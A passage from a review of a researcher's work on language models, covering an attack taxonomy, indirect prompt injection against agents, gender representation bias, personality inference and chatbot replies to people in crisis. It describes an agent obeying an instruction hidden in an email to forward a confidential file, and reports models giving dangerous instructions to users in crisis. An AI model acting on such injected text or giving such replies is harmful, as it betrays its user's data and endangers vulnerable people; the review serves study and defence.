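The clearest problem is the classification of information gathering. The group files the question about the bank's IT systems under membership inference, which they define as finding out whether particular data were part of the training set. But the person asking wants to learn about the bank, not the training set. If the chatbot finds the answer through a web search, the answer reveals nothing about the training data. The bank is also the party at risk, so this could equally be classified as an attack on a third party. The 2023 paper avoided the problem by treating information gathering as a separate area.

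Disinformation appears twice, as a possible result of model manipulation and as a type of malicious text. Similarly, the first step of the kill chain is to extract sensitive information, which sounds like information gathering, but the group calls it model manipulation. In both cases, one label describes the attacker's method and another describes the result. A rule about whether the method or the result decides the category would remove much of the overlap.

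The group does not divide attacks on third parties by the triad because, as they rightly explain, such attacks can affect any of the three properties. The second axis therefore adds nothing for one of the three targets. Other researchers have had trouble classifying the same attacks. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems that use language models, is also organised around the triad and treats misuse as part of integrity, whereas the American standards institute NIST has a separate category for it. *Securing Educational LLMs* (Zahid, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) classifies fifty attacks on models and their infrastructure but excludes attacks that people launch with the help of a model.

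None of these solutions is entirely satisfactory. A model that writes a phishing email on request is doing what its user wants, so "integrity" does not describe the problem well. Leaving such attacks out simplifies the scheme but ignores one of the main reasons people worry about language models. The difficulty arises because the triad describes harm to information, whereas disinformation and hate speech can harm people without affecting their data. One working group at the 2025 seminar separated the two concerns, using "safety" for whether a model refuses harmful requests and "security" for whether someone can hijack it, for example to leak or delete information. By these definitions, most of the third-party category and several of the 2023 experiments with ChatGPT concern safety.

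### Agents that read documents and use tools

The taxonomy describes a conversation in which a user sends prompts and a model responds. Many language models now also work as agents that read documents, search the web, run programs and send messages on a user's behalf. This also exposes them to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into a document, email or web page that the model will later read.

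Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one of them contains an instruction to forward a confidential file. The agent may obey, because the model receives the request and the emails as the same kind of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and data. This attack has no obvious place in the table. It resembles prompt tampering, since text from an attacker gets into the prompt, but nobody has intercepted anything. It is also model manipulation, and it exposes the user's confidential file.

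Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, designed their classification with such systems in mind. They sort attacks by the stage at which the attacks occur. Four of the eight stages come before anyone uses the model: data collection, the main phase of training, fine-tuning, and packaging and distribution. The other four are retrieval of documents and stored memories, prompting, tool use, and maintenance. They also add five goals to the triad: safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and agency control. Agency control means keeping a model within the limits of what the user wants, what its tools permit and what the organisation allows.

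In this scheme, the email attack begins at the retrieval stage, when the agent reads the message, and causes harm at the tool stage, when the agent sends the file. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use the term "confused deputy" for the general pattern, in which an attacker gets an agent to misuse the authority its user gave it. They propose that ordinary software, rather than the model, decide whether an action is permissible. If the agent tries to send a file because of instructions in an email, the software should refuse unless the user has independently approved it. Asking who the target is, as Derner and colleagues do, would lead a developer to this solution less directly.

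But the wider coverage comes with overlapping categories. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang allow the overlap deliberately, on the grounds that many real attacks combine several techniques. They judge that indirect prompt injection commonly affects six of the eight goals and that tool misuse affects seven, so these labels do not help much in telling attacks apart. For a simple chatbot, the older taxonomy is easier to use and makes it clearer who needs protection. For an agent, the older taxonomy's main weakness is that neither axis accounts for what the model has permission to do.

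This gap extends beyond Derner's group. Günnemann and colleagues report that experts at the seminar in November 2025 still thought the field lacked a systematic description of the threats to language models used in real applications.

### Later use and public comments

The taxonomy does not seem to have become a standard reference so far. The journal article by Derner and colleagues had four citations in the SciVal database in April 2026, although this count may not include citations of the preprint. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang cite the preprint, but only in a list of earlier surveys, and their reference names two of the four authors. They criticise taxonomies that list isolated attack names, but do not say which taxonomies they mean. The criticism applies only partly to Derner's group, who explain how attacks combine but do not build the combinations into their categories.

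Derner's more recent security papers test models instead of classifying attacks. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) found that the safeguards of models that process both text and images are still uneven, with larger gaps in languages such as Czech, Slovenian and Valencian. In the *Nature Communications* paper with Hagendorff and Oliver, the attackers are AI reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The taxonomy can cover such attacks because it sorts them by target and effect, not by who carries them out.

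In a 2023 paper, Derner and Batistič advised users not to enter private information into ChatGPT. They also pointed out that labeling harmful replies to help developers train safer models can affect the mental health of the people who do it. A year later, Derner and his co-authors on the taxonomy called it imperative to secure language models immediately. He gave a similar message at a seminar in Ljubljana in March 2026.

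## Gender bias and effects on users

Derner's security taxonomy covers attacks, but a language model can also have harmful effects when nobody misuses it. For example, if its training text mentions men far more often than women, the model may do the same in its own writing. To check this, researchers first have to count the references to each gender, which is much easier in English than in Spanish or Czech.

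In English text, a program can count nine male words (he, him, his, himself, he's, man, men, boy and boys) and their nine female counterparts, and compare the totals. This works up to a point because English shows gender mainly through pronouns and a few nouns. In Spanish, every noun is masculine or feminine, even nouns for objects, such as *el coche* (car, masculine) and *la mesa* (table, feminine). A program that counted all masculine nouns would therefore count *el coche* as a reference to a man. A short word list would miss most of the nouns that show a person's gender, such as *profesor* (male teacher) and *profesora* (female teacher).

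### Counting references to people

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias* (Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to measure how unequally texts refer to women and men. This bias is separate from stereotyping. A text that mentions five male doctors and one female doctor has a representation bias but no stereotype, while a text that mentions five male doctors and five female nurses has a stereotype but no representation bias.

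The model lists the nouns and pronouns in each sentence, classifies each one as referring to a person or not, and labels its grammatical gender. One of the group's examples is *El presidente está en la reunión* ("The president is in the meeting"). *Presidente* is masculine and refers to a person, while *reunión* is feminine and refers to a thing, so the sentence has one male reference and no female ones. A program that looked only at grammatical gender would have counted one male and one female reference.

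The model does all this in a single query, and the prompt includes five sentences that the group analysed by hand. The program then adds up the results and divides the male total by the female total. It ignores adjectives, because their gender usually follows the noun's.

The most debatable decision is to always count masculine plurals as male, even though in Spanish *los profesores* can mean male teachers or teachers of both genders. Derner and colleagues argue that using the masculine for mixed groups makes women less visible, and that naming both groups (*profesores y profesoras*) is now preferred. This is reasonable, but the published ratios do not separate these plurals from references to actual men, so someone who reads *los profesores* as including women would find the ratios too high.

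To test the method, the group labelled 100 Spanish and 100 Valencian sentences by hand and compared five models on the Spanish ones. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an F-score of 90% for Spanish and 84% for Valencian. The F-score combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the relevant words that it finds. However, these scores cover all nouns and pronouns, and only about one in ten of those words in the Spanish parliamentary texts refers to a person. The scores are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on the words that determine the ratio.

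### Ratios in Spanish and Valencian texts

The group took two random samples of 1,000 sentences from each of four Spanish collections and three groups of Valencian texts. The Valencian texts came from a collection for training the language model Aitana, and the research was part of the VIVES project.

| Texts | Language | Male references per female reference |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament proceedings (Europarl) | Spanish | 3.98 and 3.94 |
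| Web pages (CCAligned) | Spanish | 4.03 and 4.54 |
| Articles from the Global Voices website | Spanish | 4.48 and 4.39 |
| News texts for translation research (WMT-News) | Spanish | 6.04 and 5.22 |
| University of Alicante bulletin | Valencian | 2.21 and 2.88 |
| Valencian government journal and historical documents | Valencian | 2.72 and 2.41 |
| Valencian parliament journal and committee transcripts | Valencian | 2.38 and 2.03 |

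In the English translations of the Spanish sentences, the word-list method found ratios between 1.07 and 3.44. Derner and colleagues warn against comparing these directly with the Spanish figures. In one sample of 1,000 sentences from web pages, for instance, the English method found only 31 gendered words, while the Spanish method found 307 references to people. The gap between Spanish and Valencian is also hard to interpret because the Valencian texts are all official documents, which may follow stricter rules on inclusive language.

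Some words have a fixed grammatical gender whoever they refer to. For example, *persona* is feminine even when the person is a man. Such words make up 5.8% of the Spanish references to people but almost a quarter of the feminine ones. Without them, the overall Spanish ratio of masculine to feminine references would rise from about 4.6 to 5.9, so in this respect the method understates the imbalance.

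The method also counts each word that refers to a person, so the same person can be counted several times. In one of the sample analyses in the prompt, the phrase *Mi colega Sr. Allan Hofmann* ("my colleague Mr Allan Hofmann") counts as three male references, for *colega*, *Sr.* and *Allan*. A speech that politely addresses one man several times can therefore have a very high ratio.

### From training texts to stories

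In the workshop version of the paper, published in 2025, Derner and colleagues tested whether an imbalance in training data affects what a model writes. They briefly continued training three small open models on 5,000 sentences from stories that GPT-4o had written. One set of stories was only about men, another only about women, and a third mixed the two equally. Each model then wrote short stories set in places such as a hospital, a parliament and a hair salon.

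Before the extra training, the models' Spanish stories had about three male references for every female one. Training on stories about men raised the ratio to between 3.8 and 4.7, while training on mixed stories lowered it to about 2 and training on stories about women lowered it to between 1.06 and 1.14. The pattern was the same in Valencian and English.

Balanced data did not produce balanced stories, probably because fewer than 20 training steps only partly offset what a model has already learned, so reaching equality takes data with the opposite imbalance. The result probably also depends on stopping at the right time, since longer training on stories without men could push the ratio below 1. When the group trained for much longer, the stories became more repetitive. The experiment is good evidence that training data can shift the ratio, but it tested only short stories by small models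 and does not show that this would be a good way to correct a commercial chatbot.

*Gender Representation Bias Analysis in LLM-Generated Czech and Slovenian Texts* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) applied a similar method to stories by a range of models. Some models mentioned women and men almost equally often, while others mentioned men far more. So models can avoid a strong male imbalance in Czech and Slovenian, even though both languages mark gender throughout their grammar.

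### What a ratio leaves out

Derner and colleagues define gender bias relative to the share of women and men in the population. This makes sense for a huge training corpus, which should cover all kinds of subjects. For a single text or a specialised collection, however, this measure cannot distinguish unfair treatment from an accurate account of a male-dominated subject. A fair report on a men's football match, for example, would count as heavily biased because it mentions mostly men. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how many women and men were involved in the events described.

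The ratio also doesn't measure what a text says about people. An older study, included in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), had Czech, Slovak and Polish models complete sentences about people of different genders. The models produced more hurtful completions about men, mostly because of words related to violence, death and sickness. A model could therefore mention men more often and also describe them more negatively. Derner and colleagues acknowledge that detecting stereotypes or demeaning language would require analyzing context, and that their method covers only two genders.

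### Judging personality from letters

Derner's first study of users, *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (2023; journal version 2024), tested whether a chatbot can work out a person's character from a text. Derner, Kučera and colleagues used data from 155 Czechs, chosen to match the population in gender, age and education. Each participant had written four letters of 180 to 200 words: a job application, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology.

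The participants had also filled in a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). The study treats their answers as the truth. Someone close to each participant filled in the same questionnaire about them, and two trained raters without psychology degrees judged the letters. A March 2023 version of ChatGPT received the same task as the raters, in four differently worded prompts.

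By several measures, ChatGPT did better than the two raters. For agreeableness, on a scale from 0 to 4, its typical error was between 0.94 and 1.00, depending on the prompt. The raters' errors were 1.26 and 1.35, and even the people close to the participants had an error of 1.03. (The error here is the square root of the average squared difference from the participant's own score.)

Most people rate themselves as fairly agreeable, but ChatGPT gave most people a 3. Based on the published mean and spread of the participants' scores, a program that gave everyone a 3 without reading their letters would have had an error of about 0.87, which is lower than ChatGPT's.

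ChatGPT generally described people as outgoing, agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, a tendency Derner and colleagues call a positivity bias. With one prompt, it correctly identified 87% of the letters by extraverts but none of the 168 letters by introverts. The researchers suggest that the bias may come from training on human feedback, which favours positive replies. It could be a serious weakness in mental health care, where the people who most need help may score high on neuroticism. Depending on the prompt, ChatGPT recognised only 6% to 31% of the letters by people with high neuroticism.

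Correlation is a better test, because it measures whether people with higher scores on the questionnaire also get higher scores from ChatGPT. A value of 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking, and 0 no relationship. Across all letters, the correlations for extraversion were between 0.01 and 0.04, compared with 0.70 for ratings by people close to the participants. The highest for any trait was 0.16. Some types of letter gave higher correlations, with 0.21 to 0.28 for agreeableness in complaints and 0.25 to 0.33 for conscientiousness in holiday letters. The human raters also did poorly, so short letters on set topics may contain little information about personality.

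Derner and colleagues acknowledge the low correlations and limited accuracy, but call ChatGPT's performance competitive and suggest it could be useful for quick screening. The data do not support using it to screen individuals. The researchers also warn that companies or political campaigns could use personality estimates to manipulate people, and call for explicit consent.

*Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) reported better results from conversations. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot asked about personality and 0.25 in a more natural conversation. It was lowest when the chatbot only answered requests. The texts were chats instead of letters, so this is not a replication, but the results suggest that a chatbot can infer more about people by asking them questions.

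### Replies to people in a crisis

People also turn to chatbots when they are in serious distress. Derner first worked on this subject with Miguel Baidal and Oliver in *Guardians of Trust*, a paper on the risks and opportunities of language models in mental health. They presented it at a workshop in Vienna in July 2025, according to ELLIS Alicante. The larger study that followed cites it as evidence that, in some settings, language models can detect suicidal thoughts as accurately as clinicians. A model that detects a crisis also has to reply appropriately.

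In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) tested how language models reply to users in a mental health crisis. The team included psychologists, practitioners and people with their own experience of mental health problems. They collected about 239,000 messages from 12 public data sets and drew a random test set of 2,046. GPT-4o mini sorted the messages into six types of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm and acute anxiety, or labelled them as no crisis, as it did for about 60%. Five models then answered every message three times, producing 30,660 replies.

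The experts wrote a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate) for each type of crisis. For suicidal thoughts, a reply scores 1 if, for example, it encourages suicide or gives information about methods. To score 5, it must be compassionate, check for immediate danger and offer suitable local help, among other things. GPT-4o mini scored every reply three times, and a reply counted as harmful only if its average score was exactly 1.

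| Model | Harmful replies to all messages | To suicidal thoughts | To self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (OpenAI) | 0.26% | 0.35% | 1.20% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 0.47% | 1.14% | 2.88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.51% | 0.96% | 1.92% |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 0.80% | 2.19% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 2.79% | 6.40% | 17.51% |

The figures for all messages look reassuring mainly because most messages did not involve a crisis. For Grok 4 Fast, the rate for crisis messages alone is about 6.4%. The difference between the best and worst models, at least, is too large to be an accident of sampling. The rates for some of the smaller categories are much less certain. Grok 4 Fast's rate of 14% for risk-taking behaviour, for instance, comes from only 19 messages.

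GPT-4o mini had the lowest average score of the five models, although its rate of harmful replies was the second lowest. It often apologized that it could not provide the help the person needed and recommended a professional, and such replies usually scored 3. Grok 4 Fast had a higher average but more harmful replies, many of which gave dangerous instructions after a brief warning. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues rightly consider the rare harmful replies more important than the average, since a single one could be catastrophic.

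All the models had trouble with indirect messages. One person had drafted a farewell letter and asked for a checklist of what else to do before they were "gone". GPT-4o mini assumed they were leaving a job and told them to inform their manager and return company property. The message could have been about a job, but a good reply would first have asked what the person meant. The models also tended to recommend American helplines, although the team ran the experiments outside the United States.

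The study's main weakness is its use of GPT-4o mini as the judge, especially since that model was also one of those tested. It does not seem to have favoured its own replies, given their low average score. On a sample of replies, its scores were within one point of the human raters' scores 84% of the time, while the two raters were within one point of each other 95% of the time. One point is a wide margin here because it can separate a harmful reply from a merely inappropriate one. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the ranking.

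The team also notes limitations in the messages, which were in English, represented adults and did not cover the full variety of real crises. The models also received each message without earlier conversation or extra instructions, whereas a commercial chatbot may have both. Newer models were available by the time Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues published the final version in *JMIR Mental Health* in 2026.

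The study did not measure whether the replies helped anyone, and a reply can meet the experts' criteria without being much use to the person who reads it. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a survey at a German outpatient clinic, 121 of the 197 patients who answered the question had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of those 121 found it unhelpful. These patients were seeking psychotherapy, so the sample may leave out people whom a chatbot had helped enough that they didn't seek it.

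### Friendly and direct chatbots

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on how a chatbot's tone affects users. Participants imagined arriving at a railway station in an unfamiliar capital without their phone or documents, and had to find their country's embassy on a map. Some got step-by-step directions from NAVI, a chatbot based on ChatGPT. A control group had no chatbot and clicked a button to reveal each written instruction.

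The participants who used NAVI were randomly assigned to one of two versions. The friendly version was warm and encouraging and sometimes added remarks about nearby landmarks. The direct version was brief and left out social niceties. Both described the same route and had instructions not to reveal the embassy's building number.

The researchers measured success by whether participants found the embassy, and satisfaction through a questionnaire afterwards. Users of the friendly version were significantly more satisfied with the communication and found the embassy more often than users of the direct version, but the control group did best. Derner and colleagues suggest that talking to a chatbot takes extra effort, which is not worthwhile when simple instructions are enough. The result might differ for a task that people cannot break into fixed steps in advance.

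It is also uncertain whether the friendly tone itself improved performance. The friendly version repeated instructions when participants seemed confused, which could help someone find a building whatever the tone. The researchers acknowledge that they compared overall communication styles, not just wording. They would need a direct version that repeats instructions equally often to separate the two explanations.

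The study found no significant evidence that the effect of style differed between women and men, although some exploratory results suggested a difference. Participants generally did not adopt the chatbot's writing style, apart from a few features. In these short conversations, the style affected what people thought of the chatbot much more clearly than how they wrote to it.
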